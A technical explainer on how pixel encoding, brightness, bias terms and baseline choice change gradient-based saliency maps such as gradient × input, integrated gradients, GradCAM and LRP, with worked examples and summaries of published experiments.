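# How pixel brightness and uniform backgrounds affect gradient-based saliency maps

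## What saliency maps compute and where pixel values enter

A saliency map is a grid of scores, the same size as an image, for how much each pixel or region mattered to a neural network's output. People overlay it on the image as a heatmap to check a prediction, for example to see which pixels led to the label "fireboat" or which part of an X-ray led to a diagnosis. The most common methods start from gradients, because a single backward pass through the network computes the gradient for every pixel. Many of these maps also depend on how bright the pixels are and which colour is encoded as zero. This follows from their formulas, and a model with four pixels is enough to show most of the reasons.

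### From pixels to a class score

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, with one per pixel for a grey image and three (red, green and blue) for a colour image. The pixel encoding is the convention that sets which number stands for which colour. Black may be 0 and white 1, or engineers may first subtract the average colour of the training images, so that 0 stands for a medium grey and black becomes negative.

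An image classifier turns this list into one number for each class, the class score. A final step, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials.

Researchers developed most of these saliency maps on convolutional networks, which are built from filters. A filter is a small grid of weights that the network slides across the image. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath, sums the products and adds a constant, the bias. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) then keeps the result if it is positive and otherwise replaces it with zero. The resulting grid is the filter's activation map. Later layers apply their own filters to the activation maps of earlier layers, and pooling steps between them shrink the grids. By the last convolutional layer, a filter may respond to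 something like an ear or a wheel.

The gradient is the list of derivatives of the class score with respect to each pixel. Raising one pixel's value slightly changes the score, and the derivative for that pixel is the limit of the change in score divided by the change in pixel value as the latter shrinks toward zero.

### Sensitivity and contribution

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the gradient itself as the map. Their argument starts from a linear model, in which the score S is a weighted sum of the pixel values x plus a bias. There the size of a pixel's weight is a fair measure of how much the pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but near any given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives:

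raw gradient at pixel i = ∂S/∂xᵢ

Three years later Avanti Shrikumar and colleagues reported in *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) that multiplying each derivative by the pixel's own value improves the maps substantially:

gradient × input at pixel i = xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ

The product estimates, to first order, how much of the score would vanish if the pixel went to zero.

The raw gradient measures sensitivity, meaning how much a small change in each pixel would change the score, while gradient × input measures how much each pixel contributed to the score. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) calls these local and global attribution and illustrates them with two investments that grow over ten years, one by a factor of 1.05 and the other by a factor of 10. A spare dollar would grow more in the second investment.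 But if the starting sums were $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final $115,000.

The same reversal happens in images. For example, a linear model with no bias might take four pixels as input, three from a white background and one from a dark object.

| Pixel | Value | Weight (= raw gradient) | Gradient × input | Gradient × input at half brightness |
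|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Background | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Background | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Object | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.045 |
| Sum | | | 0.39 | 0.195 |

The raw gradient ranks the object pixel first, with a value nine times that of a background pixel, while gradient × input ranks it last. Both maps are arithmetically correct, but they measure different things. The raw gradient measures how the score responds to a change in brightness. Brightening the object pixel by 0.1 adds 0.09 to the score, while the same change to a background pixel adds 0.01. Gradient × input measures how much the score drops when a pixel is set to zero, which is 0.09 for the object pixel and 0.1 for each background pixel. The background as a whole supplies 0.30 of the total score of 0.39.

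Someone using the gradient × input map to find what the model is most sensitive to would pick the blank background, only because it is white. Raising the object pixel from 0.1 to 0.12 increases its product to 0.108, which ranks it above the background again, although the model has not changed. The result also depends on the reference colour. If pixel values are measured from white instead of black, the background contributes nothing and the object contributes 0.9 × (0.1 − 1.0) = −0.81.

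### Completeness and integrated gradients

Contributions, unlike sensitivities, can be checked by adding them up, because the parts should sum to the whole. In the four-pixel model, the products sum to 0.39, which is the score, and an all-black image scores zero. The general version of this check is called completeness, and a map satisfies it if its scores sum to the output for the input minus the output for a baseline, a reference image that represents "nothing there".

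Gradient × input passes the check for linear models but generally fails it for deep networks. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) show how in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, using the one-pixel function 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, which is usually called saturation. At x = 2 the output is 1 but the slope is 0, so the raw gradient and gradient × input are both 0 and account for none of the output.

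Their remedy, integrated gradients (IG), averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image x′ to the input x and multiplies by the distance travelled:

IG at pixel i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the toy function, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full output. The fundamental theorem of calculus guarantees completeness for any baseline, but the choice of baseline can change the map considerably. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for object recognition. In practice, a program approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient evaluations.

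However, IG again multiplies by the pixel's value when the baseline is black and black is encoded as zero, because the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) then equals xᵢ. In the four-pixel model, the slope is the same everywhere along the path, so IG returns 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.09 and ranks the pixels in the same order as gradient × input.

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that, for smooth enough models, any method that satisfies completeness and two other common axioms equals gradient × input plus a remainder, which is zero when the model is linear. Known faults of gradient × input might therefore carry over to all of these methods, but the remainder can be large. In *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) compared gradient × input with IG on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The mean relative difference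 between the two maps was 79% for the network AlexNet, 98% for VGG16 and 94% for ResNet-50. A fault found in gradient × input is therefore a reason to test IG for the same fault, but does not show that IG has it. The multiplier needs no such test because it appears in IG's formula.

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so it follows one linear rule around almost any image. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, proved that in general no saliency map can both depend only on that rule, as the raw gradient does, and account for the output. For an image with D pixels, the rule consists of D weights and a bias, or D + 1 numbers, but a map has only D values.

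### GradCAM and three other methods

GradCAM stops short of the pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the activation maps A¹, A², … of a late convolutional layer and compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every entry in them. Averaging the gradient over all Z positions of map k gives that map a single weight αₖ. They then add up the maps with these weights and keep the positive part:

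αₖ = (1/Z) · Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

GradCAM at position (i, j) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ · Aᵏᵢⱼ)

For VGG and AlexNet the result is a coarse grid of 14 × 14 cells, which software stretches to the size of the image.

GradCAM's formula contains no pixel values, but it resembles gradient × input applied several layers up, because it multiplies activations by gradients. Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, points out that a strict counterpart of gradient × input would multiply activation and gradient position by position, whereas GradCAM first averages the gradient over the whole map. Averaging discards information about where in the map the class score is sensitive, so a position with high activation can receive high saliency even if its gradient is zero. In some networks this makes no difference. Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *There and Back Again*,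 note that ResNets and similar designs average each activation map just before the final layer, so the gradient is the same at every position.

Three more methods come up often in the same experiments:

- SmoothGrad, from Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, averages the maps of many copies of an image, each with random noise added.
- Guided backpropagation, from *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), computes a gradient but also discards negative values at every ReLU on the way back.
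- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, starts with the score at the output and redistributes it backwards, layer by layer, so that the total stays the same.

Ancona and colleagues showed that ε-LRP, a common version of LRP, is identical to gradient × input when all the network's nonlinearities are ReLUs. Brightness therefore affects both methods in the same way in such a network.

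### Four places where pixel values enter

Pixel values can affect a saliency map through the gradient itself, multiplication by the input, multiplication by activations, and display scaling.

Pixel values enter most visibly through multiplication by the input. Gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the input itself, while IG multiplies by the input's difference from a baseline. *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial on these methods, describes the input factor as a filter that does not depend on the model. GradCAM multiplies by the activation, which the network computes from the pixels, so brightness affects the map indirectly.

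Display scaling is the processing that turns the finished scores into the image on the screen. Simonyan and colleagues take absolute values and keep only the largest of the three colour channels at each pixel. Smilkov and colleagues cap the scores at the 99th percentile, because a few extreme pixels can otherwise leave the rest of the map almost black. The GradCAM recipe in the textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* ends by rescaling the scores to the range from 0 to 1. These steps can determine which regions stand out, even though they don't change the network.

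Of the four, the gradient is the one where the effect of brightness is least obvious. ∂S/∂xᵢ is not multiplied by the pixel value, so whether brightness affects it depends on the network. A simple way to test this is to multiply the whole image by a constant.

### Multiplying the whole image by a constant

In the four-pixel model, halving the brightness leaves the raw gradient as it was and halves every entry of gradient × input. A deep ReLU network behaves in the same way if it has no bias terms. Multiply the image by a positive constant k. Every weighted sum in the first layer grows by the factor k, the ReLUs let the same entries through at k times their former size, pooling preserves the factor, and so on up to the score:

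S(kx) = k · S(x)

Differentiating both sides of S(kx) = k·S(x) with respect to the pixels shows that the gradient is the same at kx as at x, so gradient × input grows in proportion to k. Differentiating with respect to k instead, at k = 1, gives S(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ, so gradient × input sums exactly to the score. GradCAM also grows in proportion to k, because the activations are multiplied by k and their weights do not change. This growth is no longer visible once software has rescaled the maps for display. Multiplying every pixel by the same factor cannot change how the maps rank pixels in such a network, but brightness differences within an image, such as between the white background and the dark object, can still affect the ranking.

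Hesse and colleagues also concluded that if the gradient is the same at every brightness, IG with a zero baseline must equal gradient × input, because the gradient is constant along the path from the zero image to the input. To check this, they trained AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet-50 without biases. The difference between the two maps fell to 1.2%, 0.4% and 0.0%, respectively, and the share of photographs with the right label among the top five predictions dropped by less than 1.5 percentage points for each network.

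Ordinary networks do have biases, and a bias does not grow with the image. Consider a single unit, ReLU(2x − 1). At x = 0.4 it is off and its slope is 0. Double the pixel to 0.8 and the unit is on, with an output of 0.6 and a slope of 2. A change in brightness can thus switch units on and off all through a network, and each switch can alter the raw gradient. The accounts change too. Gradient × input for this unit is 1.6, and the missing −1 belongs to the bias. Srinivas and Fleuret give the general formula for ReLU networks:

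S(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ + Σⱼ bⱼ · ∂S/∂bⱼ

The b's include constants implicit in batch normalisation, a step that recentres and rescales activations. Srinivas and Fleuret observed that these constants are often much larger than the explicit biases.

The bias part can be much larger than the pixel part. For a photograph of a gazelle, Grabska-Barwińska found that ResNet-50 gave the correct class a score of 18.3, of which gradient × input accounted for 1.12. In a version retrained to work without biases, the score was 20.2 and gradient × input accounted for all of it. These complete maps were only modestly better. The signed maps became more accurate but the unsigned ones hardly did, and Grabska-Barwińska concluded that completeness is not essential for interpretability.

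Biases also make the maps depend on contrast. Hesse and colleagues took a photograph of a reflex camera, with the average colour already subtracted, and multiplied it by 0.3, which pulls every pixel towards that average. For the bias-free AlexNet, the map stayed the same up to a scaling factor. For the regular AlexNet, both the gradient × input and IG maps changed visibly. A single photograph can't show how common such changes are. The change also isn't necessarily a fault of the maps, because the regular network's accuracy fell sharply as contrast went down, so its computation was different on the low-contrast pictures.

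An IG map can change with brightness even when the gradient at the image does not. Srinivas and Fleuret construct a function of two pixels that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both pixels are at most 1 and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. For three versions of one image at rising brightness, (1.5, 1.5), (2, 2) and (4, 4), the raw gradient is always (3, 1). IG from a black baseline gives (2.5, 3.5), (4, 4) and (10, 6). The second pixel has the higher attribution in the darkest version and the lower one in the brightest, because a brighter image has a larger share of its path in the region where x₁ has the larger weight.

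A softmax makes the gradient depend on brightness even when the network has no biases. The derivative of a class probability p contains the factor p(1 − p), which shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. If two classes have scores that differ by 2, the higher-scoring class has p = 0.88 and the factor is 0.105. Tripling the brightness in a bias-free network raises the difference to 6 and p to 0.998. The factor falls to 0.0025, so the raw gradient of the probability is about forty times smaller, while the gradient of the class score does not change. Simonyan et al. and Selvaraju et al. both differentiate the pre-softmax score, which avoids this problem.

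The fireboat photograph in The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features* is an extreme case. An Inception network gave the label a probability of 0.999961, but gradient × input on that probability added up to only 0.000046. When the IG developers faded the photograph in from black, the probability levelled off once the picture passed a fifth of its full brightness. In the dim versions, the gradients were strongest on the boat and its spout of water. As the picture brightened, the gradients around the boat grew relative to those on it.

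## Re-encoding the pixels without changing the model

Brightening or fading a photograph changes the picture, so a change in the saliency map may reflect a real change in the network's computation. A cleaner test keeps the picture and the network's outputs the same and changes only the numbers that represent the colours. Any difference between the two maps then comes from the saliency method. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) ran this test in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, and several widely used methods failed it.

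### Moving the zero point

Suppose a network has learned to classify images in which black is 0 and white is 1, and someone then subtracts 1 from every pixel, so that black becomes −1 and white becomes 0. The network would misread the new numbers, but changing the biases of its first layer repairs this. A first-layer unit computes z = w·x + b before its ReLU. If m is the shift added to the pixels, the new bias is

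b₂ = b − w·m

and on the shifted image the unit computes

w·(x + m) + b₂ = w·x + w·m + b − w·m = z

Every first-layer unit therefore outputs the same value as before, so all later activations and class scores are unchanged. The weights and the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels also stay the same.

Gradient × input does change. In the four-pixel model, subtracting 1 from each pixel makes white equal to 0, so the products become 0, 0, 0 and −0.81. The object pixel, which had the smallest score on the map, now has the only nonzero one. The bias rises from 0 to 1.2, which keeps the class score at 0.39.

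In general, re-encoding xᵢ as xᵢ + mᵢ changes the product of pixel and gradient by mᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ, the shift times the raw gradient. Srinivas and Fleuret's formula splits the score of a ReLU network into a pixel part and a bias part. In the four-pixel model, the pixel part falls by 1.2, from 0.39 to −0.81, and the bias part rises by the same amount, offsetting the change.

Kindermans and colleagues used MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, white on black. Their first network had three layers of 1,024 ReLU units and was fully connected, so each first-layer unit had a weight for every pixel. They trained it for 10 passes through the data with pixels encoded from 0 to 1. They made the second network, which takes pixels from −1 to 0, from the first by changing the biases, without further training. Both networks classify 98.3% of the digits correctly.

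They were testing a property they called input invariance, which requires a saliency method to mirror the model's sensitivity to changes in the input. A transformation that does not affect the model should therefore leave the map unchanged. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan had already proposed implementation invariance, which requires equal maps for two networks that give equal outputs on all inputs. That axiom does not cover the two MNIST networks, because they give equal outputs only when each receives its own encoding.

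### Which maps changed

The raw gradient and guided backpropagation gave identical heatmaps for the two networks, but gradient × input, IG with a zero baseline and LRP gave heatmaps that differed between the networks.

On MNIST, when black is encoded as 0, gradient × input is zero across the background, whatever the gradient there, so only the strokes of the digit can receive a score. When white is encoded as 0, the fully white parts of the strokes score zero, and the background shows the raw gradient with its sign reversed. The zero-attribution colour, which is the pixel value a method must score as zero however the network uses it, has changed from black to white.

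LRP fails for a similar reason. At each unit, it divides the score among the inputs in proportion to weight times input value. In the hidden layers, those values are activations, which are the same in both networks. The two LRP calculations therefore differ only at the last step, from the first hidden layer to the pixels.

IG passed with a black baseline but failed with a baseline of zeros. For the black baseline, Kindermans and colleagues filled an image with the lowest pixel value in the data, which is 0 in the first encoding and −1 in the second. The difference between image and baseline was then the same for both networks, and so were the maps. The zero baseline is a black image for the first network but a white one for the second.

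Two further methods, PatternNet and PatternAttribution, passed because they rely on how pixels vary across the training data. For each unit they estimate a direction a in which the inputs vary together with the unit's output y. For a linear unit it is

a = cov(x, y) / (w · cov(x, y))

Adding a constant to x does not change its covariances, so a stays the same. PatternNet uses a in place of the weights in the backward pass, and PatternAttribution uses the product of w and a.

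Kindermans and colleagues also applied SmoothGrad to these methods and found that it is sensitive to the encoding when the underlying method is. The smoothed maps agreed across the two encodings for guided backpropagation, PatternAttribution and IG from a black baseline, but not for gradient × input, LRP or IG from zeros. Averaging cannot remove the effect of the shift because every noisy copy contains the same shift, whereas the random noise differs between copies and tends to cancel. For gradient × input, the two smoothed maps differ by m times the SmoothGrad map of the raw gradient.

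### Planting a picture in the map

In the bias formula, m can differ from pixel to pixel. It can be a picture added to every image in the data set, and the first-layer biases of a fully connected network will still cancel it exactly. Kindermans and colleagues first added a checkerboard, which appeared in the maps of gradient × input, LRP and IG. This time IG failed even with the black baseline. That baseline has the same value at every pixel, the minimum of the shifted data, so subtracting it leaves the checkerboard in place. PatternAttribution was again unaffected.

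They then chose the shift to produce a particular map, a hand-drawn cat. If ŝ is the desired map for one chosen digit x, the shift

m = ŝ / (∂S/∂x) − x

makes gradient × input equal to ŝ, because (x + m) · ∂S/∂x = ŝ. An exact solution would have left nothing but the cat, so they limited the shift to the range from −0.3 to 0.3, which kept the digit visible. The cat appeared in the gradient × input map of a digit that the network still classified exactly as before. It also appeared with LRP and with IG from either baseline, although the formula targets only gradient × input.

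This manipulation requires control of both the preprocessing and the first-layer biases, and anyone looking at the map would notice a cat. Kindermans and colleagues worried more about audio and language models, where a misleading pattern could pass unnoticed because the maps are hard to check by eye.

The planted pictures also depend on the fully connected first layer. A convolutional filter uses the same bias at every position, so it can cancel a shift that is uniform across the image but not a checkerboard or a cat. Planting a picture in a convolutional network's saliency maps would require a separate bias for every position, or an added layer that subtracts the picture first. The uniform-shift result carries over to ordinary image classifiers, where a change in preprocessing can introduce such a shift without any intent to deceive.

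### GradCAM under the same shift

Kindermans and colleagues did not test GradCAM, which needs convolutional activation maps that their network did not have, but its result can be derived algebraically. The first-layer biases cancel the shift, so every activation stays the same, as do the gradients with respect to the activations. Because GradCAM uses the activations as its multiplier, its map is unchanged.

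Image borders are an exception. Many convolutional networks surround the image with a frame of zeros so that filters can be centred on the edge pixels. This frame is black in the first encoding, but if it stays at zero when the pixel values shift to between −1 and 0, it becomes white and the network receives a different picture. For example, if a 3 × 3 filter has weights of 0.1, its new bias is 0.9 higher to compensate for nine pixels that are each lower by 1. In a corner, only four of the nine weights lie over the image, so the weighted sum falls by only 0.4 and the result is 0.5 too high.

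Later filters can spread this error inward, and it can reach the class score, so the outputs no longer match exactly. Padding with −1 instead of 0 restores the black frame and makes GradCAM exactly invariant again.

### Changing the scale instead of the zero point

Encodings also differ in scale. Some software stores pixels from 0 to 255 and other software from 0 to 1. To multiply the encoding by a positive constant c without changing the model, one divides the first-layer weights by c and leaves the biases alone:

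(w/c)·(cx) + b = w·x + b

Re-encoding changes only the unit in which pixel values are measured and leaves the picture the same, whereas multiplying the image by a constant without changing the network makes the picture brighter.

Multiplying every pixel by c divides the raw gradient by c, because a step of one unit in the new encoding is a change of colour 1/c as large. Gradient × input stays the same because the two factors of c cancel. For example, a pixel of 0.4 with a gradient of 0.51 has a product of 0.204. On the scale from 0 to 255, the pixel is 102 and the gradient is 0.002, so the product is still 0.204. Rescaling therefore changes the raw gradient but not gradient × input, which is the reverse of the result in the shift test.

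Dividing a whole map by 255 makes no visible difference once software has rescaled it for display. But preprocessing often scales the red, green and blue channels by different amounts. Suppose the gradient at a pixel is 0.3 for red and 0.2 for green. If the encoding doubles the red values, the red gradient falls to 0.15. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman's map, which keeps the largest absolute gradient of the three channels, then shows 0.2 from green instead of 0.3 from red. Other pixels may not change, so the ranking of pixels can change.

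Multiplying the pixels by c does not affect IG if the baseline is also multiplied by c, and a baseline of zeros stays the same when scaled. GradCAM is unaffected even at the image borders, because zero padding also stays zero. SmoothGrad again behaves like the method it wraps, provided the added noise is multiplied by c too.

The table combines results from Kindermans and colleagues with results that follow from the algebra, which are marked "derived". "Picture" means shifts such as the checkerboard, which the first-layer biases cancel exactly.

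| Map | Uniform shift | Picture added to every image | Encoding multiplied by c (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | same | same (derived) | divided by c |
| Guided backpropagation | same | same (derived) | divided by c |
| Gradient × input | changes | changes | same |
| LRP | changes | changes | same |
| IG, baseline of zeros | changes | changes | same |
| IG, uniform baseline at the data's minimum | same | changes | same |
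| PatternAttribution | same | same | same |
| GradCAM, with padding re-encoded | same (derived) | same (derived) | same |

### Moving the baseline along with the data

The changes in the IG maps probably don't count against IG. With a baseline of zeros, the two maps measure contributions relative to different colours, so there is no reason to expect them to agree. A fair test would shift the baseline together with the data.

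In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) state the matching requirement that a feature's attribution should not depend on its zero point or units, which they call Affine Scale Invariance. Their example is temperature. Suppose a model's output rises by 1 for every degree Celsius. At 20 °C, with freezing point as the baseline, temperature contributes 20. In Fahrenheit the input is 68, the baseline is 32 and the slope is 5/9, so the contribution is 36 × 5/9, which is again 20. Keeping the number 0 as the baseline in Fahrenheit would give 68 × 5/9, or about 37.8, because 0 °F is much colder than 0 °C.

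For a shifted image, IG with a shifted baseline is

IG₂ at pixel i = ((xᵢ + mᵢ) − (x′ᵢ + mᵢ)) · ∫₀¹ ∂S₂(x′ + m + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where S₂ is the score of the second network. The two m's in the multiplier cancel. Inside the integral, the second network has the same gradient at each shifted point as the first network has at the original point. The two maps are therefore exactly equal for any m, including the checkerboard and the cat. Sun and Sundararajan (2011) had proved the property for a wider family of methods in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, six years before the MNIST experiment.

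In *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, Tan (2022) repeated the experiment by adding 0.5 to MNIST pixels. Tan called the original comparison unfair because the black baseline had shifted with the data while the zero baseline had not. When Tan shifted the zero baseline too, the IG map returned to its original form. But with a cross-shaped shift, Tan reported that the map still differed from the original even when the same cross was added to the baseline, and concluded that such a shift produces an entirely new model.

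That is algebraically impossible if the data, the baseline and the first-layer biases are all shifted by the same cross. As evidence, Tan plotted the uncertainty of the network's output for images of a single uniform value and found a very different curve after the cross-shaped shift. But a uniform input to the shifted network is equivalent to a uniform image minus the cross in the original network, so the two curves describe different images. IG's path still exists in the shifted network, but it no longer consists of the images that the curve covers. A mismatch between the three shifts, such as a convolutional first layer with only one bias per filter, would better explain the reported result.

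Gradient × input always uses the number 0 as its reference, so the reference can't move with the encoding. Replacing xᵢ with xᵢ − x′ᵢ, where x′ is defined as a colour rather than a fixed number, gives it the same invariance. In the shifted four-pixel model, black is −1, and using black as x′ restores the original scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.09.

The experiment therefore shows the danger of specifying a baseline as a number, not a flaw in IG. Software that fills the baseline with zeros will change the reference colour whenever someone changes the preprocessing. Even when the colour is kept fixed, the choice of colour matters a great deal. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compared three baselines for IG on 500 ImageNet photographs with ResNet18. The evaluation score (higher is better) was 0.156 with zeros, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304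 with a blurred copy of the photograph.

Srinivas and Fleuret replied to Kindermans and colleagues that their own impossibility theorem may make such failures unavoidable, since they treat input invariance as a stronger version of depending only on the local linear rule. But IG with a moving baseline is a counterexample for re-encoding, because it satisfies completeness and is exactly invariant to the shift. The theorem concerns different images that fall under the same linear rule, not one image in two encodings.

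*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) explains a label by a smallest set of pixels that preserves it when a fixed colour or another image masks the rest. The paper proves that these explanations are input invariant, provided the masking values, which act as the reference, shift with the data. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) applies a similar test to gradients with respect to a network's parameters. It rewrites the parameters without changing the network's function and checks whether decisions based on the gradients, such as which parameters to prune, stay the same.

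### When the network is retrained for each encoding

In practice, engineers choose an encoding before training, and a network trained with a different encoding will end up with different weights. Its saliency maps can then differ both because the formula has a different zero point and because the network has learned something different. In *Feature salience*, for instance, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) retrained their networks when they swapped the codes for bright and dark.

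In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) retrained networks for each encoding, using simulated tabular data with known effects for every variable. They left the variables unchanged, divided them by their largest absolute value, or scaled them to zero mean and unit variance. They measured how closely each method's scores followed the true effects, over 200 repetitions with 12 variables each.

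Without centring, methods with a zero baseline gave less accurate and less stable scores, especially when the effects were nonlinear. Using each variable's mean as the baseline corrected this. The networks predicted about equally well under all three encodings, so the zero point is a likelier cause than a difference in what they had learned. Koenen and Wright suggest that zero is not neutral when the data are not centred on it. Kindermans and colleagues had similarly noted that normalising the data to undo the shift they had added would have let many of the failing methods pass.

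## Dark objects that disappear when gradients are multiplied by the input

Re-encoding the MNIST digits moved the zero-attribution colour from black to white. Even without re-encoding, an object of the zero-attribution colour cannot appear in a gradient × input map, however much the network relies on it. Smilkov and colleagues gave the example of a hypothetical classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background. If black is 0, the map never highlights the ball. Brocki and Chung (2020) demonstrated the effect in trained networks in *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps*. They studied Rectified Gradients, which drops small signals during backpropagation and then multiplies the result by the input.

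### Why Rectified Gradients multiplies by the input

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, designed the method to clean up raw gradients. They suspected that much of the speckle in those maps comes from irrelevant features that pass through the ReLUs along with relevant ones. To test this, they trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, after covering the upper left corner of every training image with a 10 × 10 patch of random noise. The patch held no information about the class, yet the network's raw gradient was not zero there.

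In ordinary backpropagation, a ReLU passes the gradient back whenever its activation is positive. Rectified Gradients sets a higher bar. If aᵢ is a unit's activation and Rᵢ is the gradient arriving from the layer above, the unit passes back

Rᵢ if aᵢ · Rᵢ > τ, and 0 otherwise

The threshold τ is a percentile of the products in that layer. Kim and colleagues used the 98th percentile for most comparisons, so only about 2% of the units in a layer pass anything back. Once the signal reaches the pixels, the score is

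Mᵢ = xᵢ · Rᵢ

where Rᵢ is now the gradient that has arrived at pixel i. The original method also sets negative scores to zero, a step that Brocki and Chung leave out of their formula.

Kim and colleagues justify multiplying the gradient by the activation with a small example, f = a₁ + 10a₂ − 100a₃ + 1000a₄ + b, evaluated at (3, 2, 1, 0). The largest activation is a₁, but it adds only 3 to the output. The largest gradient belongs to a₄, which adds nothing because its value is 0. The four products are 3, 20, −100 and 0, so a₂ adds the most. Kim and colleagues extend this argument backwards through the network, one layer at a time.

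The argument is more convincing for hidden units than for pixels. A zero after a ReLU means that the filter did not respond, however the pixels are encoded, whereas a zero in a pixel represents whichever colour the encoding assigns to zero.

### Squares, sunglasses and owls

For their first experiment, Brocki and Chung took 4,000 photographs from Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, and placed a black square on 2,000 of them. They chose the 2,000 at random, so the rest of a photograph did not indicate whether it contained a square. They trained a network with three convolutional layers to detect the square, and it reached 99.8% accuracy on test images. Yet Rectified Gradients gave every pixel inside the square a score of exactly zero, while the surrounding photograph received nonzero scores. Without the final multiplication by the input, the map highlighted the square.

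A pixel with a value of zero gets a score of zero whatever its gradient, so no experiment is needed to show this. The test is useful because the relevant region is known in advance, so we can be certain that the map is misleading about where the classifier finds its evidence.

For their second experiment, Brocki and Chung used CelebA, a large collection of celebrity faces, to train a variational autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the image from them. An autoencoder has no class score, so they measured how closely a face's compressed form matched a direction representing "eyeglasses" and took gradients of that similarity. On faces with sunglasses, Rectified Gradients highlighted the areas around the dark lenses but not the lenses themselves. When they removed the multiplication by the input, the lenses appeared in the maps.

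For the third, they applied ResNet-50 to ImageNet photographs of great grey owls, with pixel values rescaled from [0, 255] to [−0.5, 0.5]. Zero is then a middle grey, about 127.5 in each colour channel. Multiplying the gradients by the input suppressed the grey plumage in the maps, and the plumage reappeared when they dropped the multiplication.

The sunglasses and owls are weaker evidence than the squares, because nobody knows independently which pixels those networks relied on. Brocki and Chung judged the new maps to be better by looking at a handful of pictures. Their scatter plots of score against pixel value do support the narrower claim that, with the multiplication but not without it, scores shrink towards zero as pixel values approach zero.

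### Bright areas gain what dark areas lose

Multiplying gradients by the input gives bright pixels higher scores than dark pixels with the same gradient. A pixel with a value of 0.9 scores nine times as high as one with a value of 0.1. Kris Sankaran's course notes *Saliency Maps* introduce the multiplication as a way to downweight the background. That works for white digits on black, but it gives a white background more weight relative to darker objects.

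The threshold at the end of the original method can also remove dark objects. If brightening a dark object lowers the network's score, the gradient at that object's pixels is negative. With pixels encoded from 0 to 1, the product of gradient and input is negative even for a dark grey pixel, so the threshold sets it to zero.

### Why normalising the input does not help

Normalisation subtracts one constant from each pixel value and divides the result by another. The division, like any change of scale, has no effect on the product of gradient and input, but the subtraction changes which colour has the value zero. The table lists the factor that multiplies the gradient under four encodings.

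| Pixel encoding | Black | Middle grey | White | Colour that always scores zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | black |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | middle grey |
| −1 to 0 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | white |
| 100 to 101 | 100 | 100.5 | 101 | none |

Centring pixel values around zero makes black objects visible in the saliency map, but mid-grey objects disappear because their values are now close to zero. Black and white pixels are multiplied by values of equal size but opposite sign, so if they have the same gradient, one appears as evidence for the class and the other as evidence against it.

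Nobody uses the encoding in the last row, but it shows how large a shift would be needed to remove the blind spot by shifting alone. The factor is nearly the same for every colour, so the map is almost the raw gradient multiplied by 100. A large enough shift therefore has nearly the same effect as not multiplying by the input.

In practice, preprocessing usually treats the colour channels separately. The code in *Saliency Maps* subtracts 0.485 from red, 0.456 from green and 0.406 from blue before passing a photograph to ResNet18. The colour that gets zero attribution is then a slightly brownish grey, about (124, 116, 104) on the scale from 0 to 255. A pixel with a red value of 124 also gets almost no score from its red channel, whatever its green and blue values are.

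In *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) tested the shift on images for which they knew the right answer. They drew circular and square frames on a grid of 65 × 65 pixels and trained a convolutional network to decide which shape covered more area, which it did correctly slightly more than 99% of the time. Frame pixels had a value of 1 and background pixels 0, so each frame pixel should count for or against the prediction and the background should score zero.

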